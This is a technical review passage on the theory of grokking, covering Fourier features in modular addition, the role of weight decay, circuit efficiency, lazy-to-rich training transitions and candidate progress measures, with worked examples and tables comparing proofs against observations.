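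In the full addition table, this signature is uninformative. With p = 3 and a = 1, the three possible values of b give the answers 1, 2 and 0, so each answer is equally likely. The largest terms of the gradient therefore cancel. What remains is a term that involves the second number and the answer together, and for the weight on a = 1 it contains

(v₀w₁ + v₁w₂ + v₂w₀) / 3

The general rule, including weight decay of strength λ, is

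uₓ′ = c · [average over j of vⱼwⱼ₊ₓ − (mean of v)(mean of w)] − λuₓ

where c is proportional to the curvature of the activation at zero. The index j + x wraps round at p. A change of x therefore just shifts w against v, and one can write each shift as a matrix. All these matrices commute, so they have a common set of eigenvectors, which are patterns that a shift changes only by a constant factor.

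These patterns are easy to find. If a shift by one place multiplies a pattern by a factor ω, then p shifts multiply it by ωᵖ. But p shifts restore the original pattern, so ωᵖ must be 1. The only patterns that satisfy this are the Fourier waves. Rewriting the weights in terms of them splits the equations into separate sets, one for each frequency r:

û′ ≈ C · ŵ · (conjugate of v̂) − λû

v̂′ ≈ C · ŵ · (conjugate of û) − λv̂

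ŵ′ ≈ C · ûv̂ − λŵ

Here û, v̂ and ŵ are complex numbers that give the size and phase of the wave at frequency r, and C is a positive constant. In each neuron, the phases of û and v̂ come to add up to the phase of ŵ. If the two inputs share weights, this is the doubled-phase rule of He and colleagues.

We can test the argument by changing the activation function. A linear function has no curvature, and tanh has none at zero, so neither supplies the term that produces waves. Wang and colleagues found that networks with a linear activation could barely fit the training data, and networks with tanh generalised poorly. Quadratic and ReLU networks generalised well under suitable weight decay. But the expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU, because it has a kink at zero.

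A stronger test is to predict the components for another task. Wang and colleagues used XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, on the numbers 0 to 63. The same calculation gives patterns of +1 and −1, each the parity of some subset of the six bits. During training, neurons did concentrate on single patterns of this kind. One could therefore define a sparsity measure for XOR in advance. But the calculation requires the full table of answers, and it doesn't by itself predict when the network will generalise.

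### Weight decay as a threshold

Weight decay enters the equations of Wang and colleagues in a simple way. Suppose a frequency would take off at time s without weight decay. With decay, it takes off at

t = −(1/λ) · log(1 − λs/C)

provided that s is less than C/λ. Otherwise it never takes off. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. A frequency with s = 5 then takes off at t = 6.9 and one with s = 9 at t = 23, while one with s = 11 fades away. Stronger decay therefore eliminates more frequencies and delays the others.

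The experiments used p = 113 and a network with a hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, trained on 80 per cent of the addition table with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. Most neurons shrank towards zero, while a few grew, each concentrated on a single frequency. Without weight decay, the network fitted all its training data but scored zero on the unseen pairs, and with too much weight decay it learned nothing.

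These runs don't provide a measure that changes before accuracy does, since Wang and colleagues report that the concentrated neurons grew at the same time as accuracy improved. In the equations, decay selects among frequencies while all the weights are small, which is a different process from the removal of memorised answers after the network has fitted its data.

### What missing pairs do to the argument

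When pairs are missing from the table, the cancellation that exposes the waves is no longer exact. Wang and colleagues prove that the wave-building term survives in a partial table and that the error averages zero over random choices of the training set. For correct labels and a learning rate of 1, the variance of the error is at most of order

(1 − ρ)/(ρp³) × (c₁²ε² + c₂²ε⁴)

where ρ is the share of the table in the training set, ε is a bound on the weights, and c₁ and c₂ are the slope and curvature of the activation at zero.

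An average over training sets offers little reassurance about a single run, which uses the same pairs at every step. The error can also be much larger than the signal. If the weights are independent random numbers of typical size ε, the wave-building term is roughly c₂ε²/p^1.5, while the error is roughly

c₁ε · √((1 − ρ)/ρ) / p^1.5

The signal scales with ε² and the error with ε, so smaller starting weights make the error larger relative to the signal. Wang and colleagues mainly used GELU, a smooth activation similar to ReLU, with starting weights of about 0.022. With those values and the 30 per cent of the table that Nanda and colleagues used, the error is about 40 times the signal at the start (a rough calculation, not a result from the paper). With a quadratic activation, c₁ is zero and the error is only about twice the signal.

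On this estimate, a GELU network trained on 30 per cent of the table would at first respond mostly to which examples happened to be in its training set. That fits with networks memorising first, but it doesn't explain why the waves grow later. However, Wang and colleagues found that their predicted gradient could reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more with the actual gradient. The wave-building term gets stronger as the weights grow and align, which may explain the difference.

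Their work on wrong labels gives another reason why memorisation has a head start. Early in training, two examples reinforce each other if they share an input number and a label. Two correctly labelled examples never do, because changing one input changes the sum. If the training set covers the full table and a tenth of the labels are random, a wrongly labelled example is reinforced by about two others on average, and a correctly labelled one by about 0.2. As expected, the loss on the wrong labels fell faster at first than the loss on the correct ones.

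### Do the starting weights reveal the winning frequencies?

If we could predict a network's key frequencies from its starting weights, we could use restricted loss during a run. The evidence so far covers only which frequency comes to dominate each neuron, on very small problems. Wang and colleagues trained 50 neurons on the full addition table for p = 7, then ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly in 93 per cent of those. With p = 7 there are only three frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

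This is good evidence that the simplified equations capture the competition between frequencies. It is less useful as a forecast, because the prediction comes from simulating the equations rather than from a formula, and the score excludes neurons in which no frequency won. The test also used the full table, so the network had no unseen pairs.

Explaining the step from individual neurons to key frequencies is harder. In the network of He and colleagues with p = 23, a separate lottery determined each neuron's frequency, and the 512 neurons were enough to cover all eleven frequencies. A theory of why a transformer keeps only a handful would need to describe how neurons influence one another through the shared embedding, but both sets of equations treat neurons as independent.

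Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, do allow neurons to interact. In their approximation for two-layer networks with small starting weights, most neurons are dormant and training alternates between two steps. Dormant neurons first turn towards the most useful direction available. When one becomes active, the active neurons adjust to reduce the loss. For modular addition with a quadratic activation, the network learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the encoding of the input numbers. But if the encoding has a separate entry for each number, all frequencies are equally strong and this rule doesn't predict an order.

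### How close this comes to restricted loss

Neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about restricted or excluded loss. But a short calculation from the equations of He and colleagues gives a partial result. A neuron's average contribution to the right answer at a given frequency is

S = ½ · α²β · cos D

and the four equations imply

S′ = ½p · α²(α² + 4β²)

The right-hand side is always positive, so S keeps rising even while α and β shrink. If the phases are evenly spread, the logits kept for restricted loss are a sum of terms S cos(w(a+b−c)), where each S is now summed over neurons. Increasing any S raises the correct answer's logit relative to the others, so the restricted loss must fall.

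A justification needs this kind of statement, but this one holds only under the equations' assumptions. Under these assumptions, the network trains on every pair, so there are no unseen pairs and no plateau, and the ordinary loss falls as well. The equations also require every answer to have a probability close to 1/p, whereas on the plateau the network already gives its training answers probabilities close to 1. The calculation can't be extended to excluded loss, because the equations contain no memorised answers.

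To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 75 per cent of the addition table for p = 23, with AdamW and a weight decay of 2. They tracked phase misalignment, Fourier sparsity and the size of the weights. Sparsity rose and the phases roughly aligned during memorisation, which ended at about step 2,200. The test loss then dropped sharply while the weights kept growing. From about step 10,000, the weights shrank and the remaining errors slowly disappeared. They attribute the sharp drop, without proof, to weight decay removing the weaker frequencies while the loss still strengthens the dominant one.

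This run is also an unusual example of grokking because test accuracy was already around 70 per cent, well above chance, by the end of memorisation. It was this high because the architecture treats (a, b) and (b, a) identically and most test pairs had their mirror image in the training set. The network failed completely on the test pairs whose mirror image was missing from it.

Exact solutions might eventually explain part of why gradient descent builds Fourier features. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) study gradient flow for approximating tensors, which are tables with several indices. They describe the three-index case as closely related to modular addition, but they announce a complete solution only for a symmetric two-index case.

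*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey that argues for a physics-like theory of training, lists ten open directions, but this problem isn't one of them. The closest are developing solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning and formally defining features. Elsewhere, Simon and colleagues do call for work on how and why mechanisms form during training, and cite grokking and progress measures as an example of existing interest.

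The first table compares the assumptions of the theorems with the experiment of Nanda and colleagues.

| | Nanda and colleagues' experiment | Theorems of He and colleagues | Theorems of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer with a trained embedding | One hidden layer | One hidden layer |
| Activation | ReLU | Quadratic, plus a one-step result for ReLU | Smooth near zero, with curvature |
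| Training pairs | 30 per cent of the table | All | All for the wave equations; an error bound for partial tables |
| Starting weights | Random | Very small, with equal sizes | Very small |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Gradient flow | Gradient flow |
| Weight decay | 1 | None | Included |
| Period | From fitting to generalisation | While all answers are about equally likely | While the weights are small |

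The second separates what these two papers prove from what researchers have observed.

| Step | Proved | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Waves can solve the task | Yes, for quadratic and ReLU networks | In trained networks of several kinds |
| The main part of the gradient splits into separate waves | For the full table and small weights | Predicted gradient can closely match the actual one |
| Input and output phases align | For the full table and small weights | Also in ReLU networks trained on part of the table |
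| One frequency wins in each neuron | For equal starting sizes and small weights | Also in ReLU networks with ordinary starting weights |
| The whole network keeps only a few frequencies | No | In Nanda and colleagues' transformers |
| Waves keep strengthening after the network fits its training data | No | In grokking runs |
| Restricted loss falls during the plateau | No | In Nanda and colleagues' five runs |
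| Excluded loss rises during the plateau | No | In Nanda and colleagues' five runs |

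## Does regularisation explain the slow progress after the training data are fitted?

Weight decay is the leading explanation for why a network keeps changing after it fits its training data. Many different settings of the weights fit the same examples with nearly the same training loss. Weight decay favours settings with smaller weights, so it can slowly move a network from a solution that stores answers to one that uses a rule. Most of the theorems about this movement prove only that the weights shrink, not that a general solution is forming.

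### Experiments with less weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed some form of regularisation to grok, and took longer to do so with less weight decay. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a simpler network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained by ordinary gradient descent on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97. The network fitted its training data within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed close to chance until about ten million.

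Weaker weight decay and larger starting weights both delayed the jump in test accuracy. Stronger decay brought it forward, but very strong decay eventually made training accuracy collapse. Without weight decay, the network still generalised in the end, but not sharply.

Weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 37 per cent of their size in five million steps in this experiment and in 1,000 steps in the main run of Nanda and colleagues. Test performance improved sharply after about two of these periods in the first case and nine in the second. Weight decay seems to set the scale of the delay but not its exact length, although the two experiments also used different optimisers.

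Small weights can't be the whole explanation. Doubling every weight in Lyu and colleagues' network multiplies all its outputs by four, which leaves the top-ranked answer unchanged. The network can therefore give the same answers with large weights as with small ones, so the weights have to change direction as well as size. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues doubt Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's suggestion that a favourable range of weight norms can by itself explain generalisation.

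### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, offer a reason why shrinking the weights would change their direction. As Song and Ye (2026) summarise it in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a memorising circuit forms quickly and a generalising circuit forms slowly, but the generalising circuit produces the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

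A small invented example shows the trade. Suppose each circuit gives the correct answer a lead proportional to the sum of its squared weights. The constant is 0.5 for the memorising circuit and 2 for the generalising one. A lead of 10 on the training examples could then come from any of these combinations:

| Lead from memorising circuit | Lead from generalising circuit | Sum of squared weights |
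|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

The training loss is the same in every row, but if a network passed through the rows from top to bottom, its restricted loss would fall and its excluded loss would rise.

The account also predicts how the amount of data affects grokking. A memorising circuit needs larger weights to store more examples, while a circuit that implements a rule needs the same weights however many examples it covers. If the figure of 20 is for 1,000 examples and grows in proportion to their number, the two circuits have the same figure at 250 examples. Below that, weight decay favours memorising. A network that has already grokked should therefore lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a small enough subset, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. Near the point where the two figures are equal, a network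 should generalise late and only partly, which they call semi-grokking. They observed both effects, which is good support for the account because neither follows from the original observation of grokking.

Comparing the costs of two solutions doesn't show how training gets from one to the other, but in this example we can work that out. Let a² and b² be the sums of squared weights of the memorising and generalising circuits, and let g be the strength with which the training loss still pushes for a larger lead. Under gradient flow,

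a′ = (g − λ)a

b′ = (4g − λ)b

On the plateau the memorising circuit stays constant, so g must equal λ. The generalising circuit then grows according to b′ = 3λb, and its lead grows exponentially at a rate of 6λ. If weight decay removes 0.1 per cent of each weight per step, the lead grows by about 0.6 per cent per step and takes around 2,300 steps to grow a millionfold.

In this example, the generalising circuit's lead must increase at a known rate throughout the plateau. This conclusion assumes that both circuits exist from the start and don't interfere with each other. Nobody has proved the conclusion for the circuits in a transformer.

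The same equations show why removing weight decay might prevent grokking. With λ = 0, b grows as the fourth power of a. If the generalising circuit starts with a millionth of the memorising circuit's lead, it catches up only when the memorising lead has risen from 10 to 1,000, making the total lead 2,000. The cross-entropy gradient would then be around e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. According to *To Grok Grokking*, Prieto and colleagues traced the absence of grokking without regularisation to rounding errors. In this example, exact arithmetic wouldn't help much, because the time required grows roughly exponentially with the lead.

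Merrill and colleagues' experiments on sparse parity also fit the competition account. A small subnetwork that computes the parity grows and takes over from a dense one that has memorised the data. The total weight norm might not reveal this, because one subnetwork's weights grow while the other's shrink.

### The speed of memorising

Efficiency explains which solution a model ends up with, but for generalisation to come late, memorising must also be faster than generalising. Song and Ye tested this with small transformers of different sizes, trained on half of the modular division table. They measured how long each model took to generalise and, to estimate pure memorising time, how long the same model took to fit random labels containing as much information as the real training labels.

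Small models took longer to memorise than to generalise, and they generalised with no delay even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Both times fell as models got larger, but memorising time fell faster. Consistent grokking, meaning delayed generalisation in all ten runs, began near the model size at which the two times were equal. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which consistent grokking began was closely correlated with that size (rank correlation 0.988), but was typically about 32 per cent smaller.

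Song and Ye fitted curves to the two times and used them to predict that no model, whatever its size, would grok consistently above p ≈ 168. They then found five cases of consistent grokking above that value, at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Their prediction therefore got the trend right but put the limit too low.

A researcher could use this approach to predict whether there will be a delay, but it requires separate training runs and a new calibration for each setting. The measured generalising time also includes any memorising that happens along the way, so it isn't fully independent of the memorising time.

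### Lazy and rich training

Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as a transition from lazy training, in which the network behaves like a kernel machine with fixed features, to rich training, in which its features change. Multiplying the output by a large factor makes training lazier, because the weights can then fit the data by moving less. Suppose the output is A(w² − 1), w starts at 1 and the target is 10. If A is 1,000, w only has to rise to 1.005, and the output's sensitivity to w changes by 0.5 per cent. If A is 10, w has to reach 1.41, and the sensitivity changes by 41 per cent.

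According to Song and Ye, Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to the scale of the outputs, the amount of data and how well the initial features suit the task. Weight decay is one way to end the lazy phase, but it isn't essential to this account.

Lyu and colleagues proved how this happens when the starting weights are large and the decay is small. Their theorem covers smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c to the power L, where L is a fixed number. The weights start at α times a fixed vector v, chosen so that all the outputs are zero. In the classification case, they prove that until just before time (log α)/λ the weights are close to

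α · e^(−λt) · v

The size of the weights therefore falls exponentially while their direction barely changes, and the network classifies like a kernel machine that uses the network's initial features. The outputs are so sensitive to the weights' direction that a tiny change in it can fit the training data. Around time (log α)/λ, the outputs are no longer so sensitive, and the network has to change its features to keep fitting the data. It then moves towards a solution that classifies the training examples with a large margin relative to the size of its weights.

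For α = 100, L = 2 and λ = 0.0001, the transition occurs at about t = 46,000. By half that time, the weights have shrunk to a tenth of their starting size and the sensitivity to a hundredth, but the classifier has barely changed. These figures are only illustrative because the theorem holds in the limit of large α.

The weight norm provably improves during this plateau, and its logarithm falls in a straight line towards a known level, which allows a rough forecast. But the norm, α · e^(−λt), depends only on the starting size, the weight decay and the time, so it contains the same information as the step count and can't be used to tell whether a rule is forming. The change in the weights' direction also grows smoothly, roughly in proportion to e^(Lλt), but during this phase it points towards the kernel solution, which may be the one that generalises badly.

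Lyu and colleagues constructed data for which the early solution generalises and the late one doesn't, so test accuracy starts out perfect and then collapses. They call this misgrokking. Judged by the weight norm, training would seem to be making progress in this case too. *To Grok Grokking* also notes that the late-phase result guarantees only a point that satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum, and such a point may not be the best solution or generalise.

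### Slow movement along the solutions

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a more general version of the slow phase. They analyse gradient flow with weight decay,

w′ = −(gradient of the training loss) − λw

as λ becomes very small. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay and arrive at a continuous set of solutions. At times of order 1/λ, they move along that set. With time measured in units of 1/λ, the movement is

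w′ = −Pw

where P keeps only the part of w that points along the set of solutions. It follows that the squared norm falls at a rate of 2‖Pw‖², so it must keep falling until no direction along the set would make the weights smaller.

Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the test loss improves. For example, if a network has two weights, u and v, and outputs their product, then u = 4 and v = 0.25 fit a target of 1 exactly. Weight decay slowly moves them to u = v = 1, which lowers the sum of their squares from 16.1 to 2, but the output stays close to 1 throughout. The weight norm is a useful progress measure only if the weight changes that reduce it also change the outputs on unseen inputs, which depends on the task.

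The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes cross-entropy training that fits every example, because those weights would grow forever without decay.

An almost flat weight norm, like the one Lin and Wang recorded on their parity-matching task, is a problem for the norm as a measure but not necessarily for weight decay as the cause. In the two-circuit example, the generalising circuit's lead can grow from a millionth to a hundredth of the total while the sum of squared weights falls by less than 1 per cent. Boursier and colleagues' equation leads to a similar conclusion. It limits the distance the weights can travel to

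√(time in units of 1/λ × half the fall in the squared norm)

At Lin and Wang's settings, 5,000 epochs equal 25 of these units. Even if the norm fell by only 4 per cent in that time, the weights could move by about their own length, so they can change direction substantially while the norm stays nearly flat. This calculation is rough because those networks used AdamW and strong decay.

### A complete proof for ridge regression

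*To Grok Grokking* proves that all three stages of grokking (early fitting, poor test performance and eventual generalisation) occur in a linear model with m fixed features and n training examples, where m > n. The correct answers come from a model of the same kind with weights θ*. The starting weights θ₀ are random with variance ν², and training uses gradient descent on the squared error with weight decay λ.

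The proof splits the weights into two parts. One part affects the outputs on the training examples, and gradient descent fits it quickly. The other part lies in directions that no training example touches. It has no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay acts on it:

invisible part at step t = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × invisible part at the start

A new example does touch those directions, so the leftover random weights spoil the predictions until decay has removed them.

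Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first at which the test error is down to c, where c is at least ε. If λ is small enough and n and m − n are large enough, then with high probability

t₁ ≤ n · log(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ log[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ)

and the test error eventually falls to ε. Here b limits the length of the feature vectors, μ measures how strongly the training data constrain the weakest direction they touch, and σ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction. The delay is at least the second bound minus the first. Only the second contains λ, so halving the weight decay doubles it.

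The main experiments use m = 1,000, n = 100, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and c = ε = 0.01, with normally distributed features of total variance 1 and ‖θ*‖ = 1. For such features, μ is about 0.47 and the paper gives tighter versions of the bounds:

1. t₁ is at most 100 × log(1,400,000)/0.935, or about 1,500 steps.
2. t₂ is at least log(11.25)/0.000202, or about 12,000 steps.
3. The delay is therefore at least 10,500 steps. With λ = 0.00001, it would be at least 118,000.

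We can also calculate the typical test error directly from the update rule, once the network has fitted its training data.

| Step | Typical test error |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 0.017 |
| 23,000 | 0.010 |
| No further improvement | 0.0009 |

The size of the invisible part meets most of the requirements for a progress measure. It is guaranteed to shrink at every step, it causes the bad predictions, and we can compute it from the weights and the training inputs alone. We also know its rate of decline in advance, so we can use it to make forecasts. But it doesn't reveal hidden progress, because the test error falls along with it from the start. As the paper notes, the squared error in such models usually falls smoothly, and a plateau appears only when a threshold is used to convert that error into an accuracy.

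The worked case is also a weaker example of learning than the bounds suggest. A model that predicted zero for every input would have a test error of 0.001, already below the threshold of 0.01. The trained model "generalises" because the effect of its random starting weights fades, and it ends up only about 10 per cent better than predicting zero. If the features vary equally in all directions, this small improvement is unavoidable under the theorem's conditions, because a calculation from the paper's constants shows that any stricter ε would require more than m examples. The theorem can cover real learning if the correct answers depend on a few strong features.

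### Uniform embeddings

Gu and colleagues try to explain why so many different progress measures work for modular arithmetic. They argue that weight decay makes the embedding uniform, so that neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings, and that the model can then reuse the answers of nearby training pairs for unseen pairs. In their view, earlier measures such as Fourier sparsity capture this uniformity indirectly. They propose to measure it directly with the main embedding difference (MED), the average distance between the embeddings of i and i + 1. For four primes between 47 and 379, the MED curve resembled the test loss curve.

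The theory behind MED is weak. The theorem used to justify it is that once the weights are small enough, some positive number exceeds the average distance between neighbours. As stated, this is true of any finite list of embeddings. MED also falls whenever the whole embedding shrinks, even if its shape stays the same.

Trained networks don't always place neighbouring numbers close together, either. On a circle with frequency k, the distance between neighbours is 2 sin(πk/p), which is almost the full diameter when k is close to p/2. The main network of Nanda and colleagues generalised, but if its five key frequencies had equal strength, the squared distance between neighbours would be about 13.9, compared with an average of about 10 for two numbers chosen at random.

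Gu and colleagues also report results that limit MED's usefulness. In transformers with more layers, it kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down. When they excluded a square block of the addition table modulo 97 from training, the best test accuracy dropped from 99 per cent for the smallest block to 57 per cent for the largest. They conclude that uniformity isn't enough for grokking and that the training examples must also be well spread over the table. As a progress measure, MED at best follows the test loss, so it gives no advance warning.

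### Grokking without weight decay

Several results show that weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in general. *To Grok Grokking* cites Gromov's two-layer networks, which grokked modular arithmetic without any regularisation, and Recursive Feature Machines grok without gradient descent on weights. Boursier and colleagues had suggested that weight decay might still be necessary in regression tasks.

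Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a model trained on squared error can grok without it, at least when one measures generalisation by accuracy. Each input has one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number s, and d noise features that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

u · v · (core feature) + (weighted sum of noise features)

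The noise weights adjust quickly and fit most of the training labels by chance correlations. The core strength θ = s · u · v should be 1, but it grows slowly because the core feature is small. Without weight decay, and with n examples and u = v at the start, it approximately follows

θ′ = 2s(1 − d/n) · θ(1 − θ)

This is logistic growth, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The table applies the equation to the values from one of their experiments (n = 400, d = 360 and s = 0.01), with θ starting at 0.01 after the noise weights have settled.

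| Time | θ | log(θ/(1 − θ)) | Test accuracy | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 50% | 11 |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | −2.2 | 51% | 27 |
| 2,300 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 63% | 102 |
| 3,100 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 95% | 167 |
| 3,770 | 0.95 | 2.9 | Over 99.9% | 190 |

Training accuracy is already about 99.9 per cent in the first row, but about a tenth of the original training loss remains because 360 noise features can't fit 400 labels exactly. This remaining loss drives the slow phase. If the noise features outnumber the examples, they fit every label exactly, nothing strengthens the core, and test accuracy stays at chance. High training accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that regularisation must cause the later changes.

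The model also clearly groks with a rising weight norm, like the real networks that Golechha and Kumar's group reported. In the table, the sum of squared weights rises about seventeenfold because a small core feature needs large weights. Gning and Dohmatob cite a 2025 paper by Notsawo and colleagues that also shows that a falling norm isn't a universal sign of generalisation.

Here the third column is a good progress measure. It rises in a straight line while test accuracy is still close to chance, and one can use the equation to extrapolate it to the level needed for 95 per cent accuracy. To compute it, one must know which feature is the core one, much as one must know the key frequencies to compute restricted loss. The required level also depends on the noise. At θ = 0.83, test accuracy is 95 per cent with 360 noise features but about 71 per cent with 395, so a forecaster would have to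 measure the interference as well as the core.

Adding weight decay to this model delays generalisation. In the same experiment, a decay above about 0.00017 keeps test accuracy from reaching 95 per cent. The logic of circuit efficiency still applies, but here the general solution is the less efficient one. Its sum of squared weights is about 200, compared with 9 for the noise weights that memorise the labels.
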